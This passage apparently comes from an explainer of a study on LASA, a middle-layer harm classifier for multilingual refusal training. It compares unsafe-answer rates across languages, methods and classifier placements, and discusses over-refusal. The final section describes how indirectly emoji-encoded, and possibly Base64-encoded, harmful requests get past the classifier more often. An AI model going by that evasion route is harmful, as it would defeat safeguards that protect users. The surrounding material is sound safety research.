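| Qwen2.5-7B | ORPO | 50.5 | 28.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | SFT | 41.5 | 19.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | KTO | 22.0 | 12.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | ORPO | 25.5 | 18.5 |

The classifier helps in all six cases, so most of the improvement does not come from the choice of training method.

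On HarmBench in Bengali, ORPO alone did slightly better than LASA, with 14 percent unsafe answers against 16 in Qwen and 15 against 17 in Llama. The percentages suggest about 100 requests per language, so a gap of two points is about two answers. When Yang and colleagues combined ORPO with the classifier, unsafe Bengali answers in Qwen averaged 5.5 percent over the two benchmarks, compared with 13 percent for ORPO alone. LASA's weaker Bengali results are therefore not evidence against the classifier. LASA trailed ORPO by more in Javanese on HarmBench, where 6 percent of Qwen's answers were unsafe with LASA and 1 percent with ORPO.

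The position of the classifier also matters. In Llama, an average of 2.8 percent of answers were unsafe with the classifier at the bottleneck and 8.0 percent with it at the final layer, compared with 4.4 percent for plain KTO, which has no classifier. A badly placed classifier can therefore be worse than none, perhaps because the model learns to answer normally whenever the notice is missing.

But the researchers compared the bottleneck only with two layers near the input and two near the output. This is good evidence for detecting harm somewhere in the middle of the network, though it does not show that their formula finds a better layer than, for example, one three layers later.

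The comparison also does not show how much of the final training is necessary. Giving the original model the same notice whenever the classifier detects harm would show how well the notice works by itself. Another useful test would be to remove the notice after training. If the model then went back to answering harmful Swahili requests, LASA would have added a way to refuse that relies on the notice, without repairing the model's original refusal mechanism.

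#### Harmless requests and emoji

The safety scores cover only harmful requests, so a model could improve them by refusing too much. The models did about as well on general exams after LASA as before, which rules out widespread refusal of ordinary questions. Harmless requests that look harmful are a harder case, and Yang and colleagues left ambiguous requests out of their study. Balani and Panda's English-trained probe had trouble with such requests in Swahili in the same Qwen model. LASA's classifier may do better because it was trained on three languages and reads a different layer.

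Yang and colleagues also tested a surface form unlike any of the training languages, using harmful requests written partly in emoji. Some were close to word-for-word equivalents, while others required the reader to work out the meaning. For the close equivalents, LASA and ORPO each left 3 percent of answers unsafe, down from 29 percent for the original model. For the indirect ones, LASA left 11 percent unsafe and ORPO left 4 percent. A model may need several steps of reasoning to understand an indirect message, and a classifier that reads a single middle layer before the answer begins cannot use conclusions the model reaches later. Base64 could cause the same difficulty if the model has to decode a request before it can recognise the harm.
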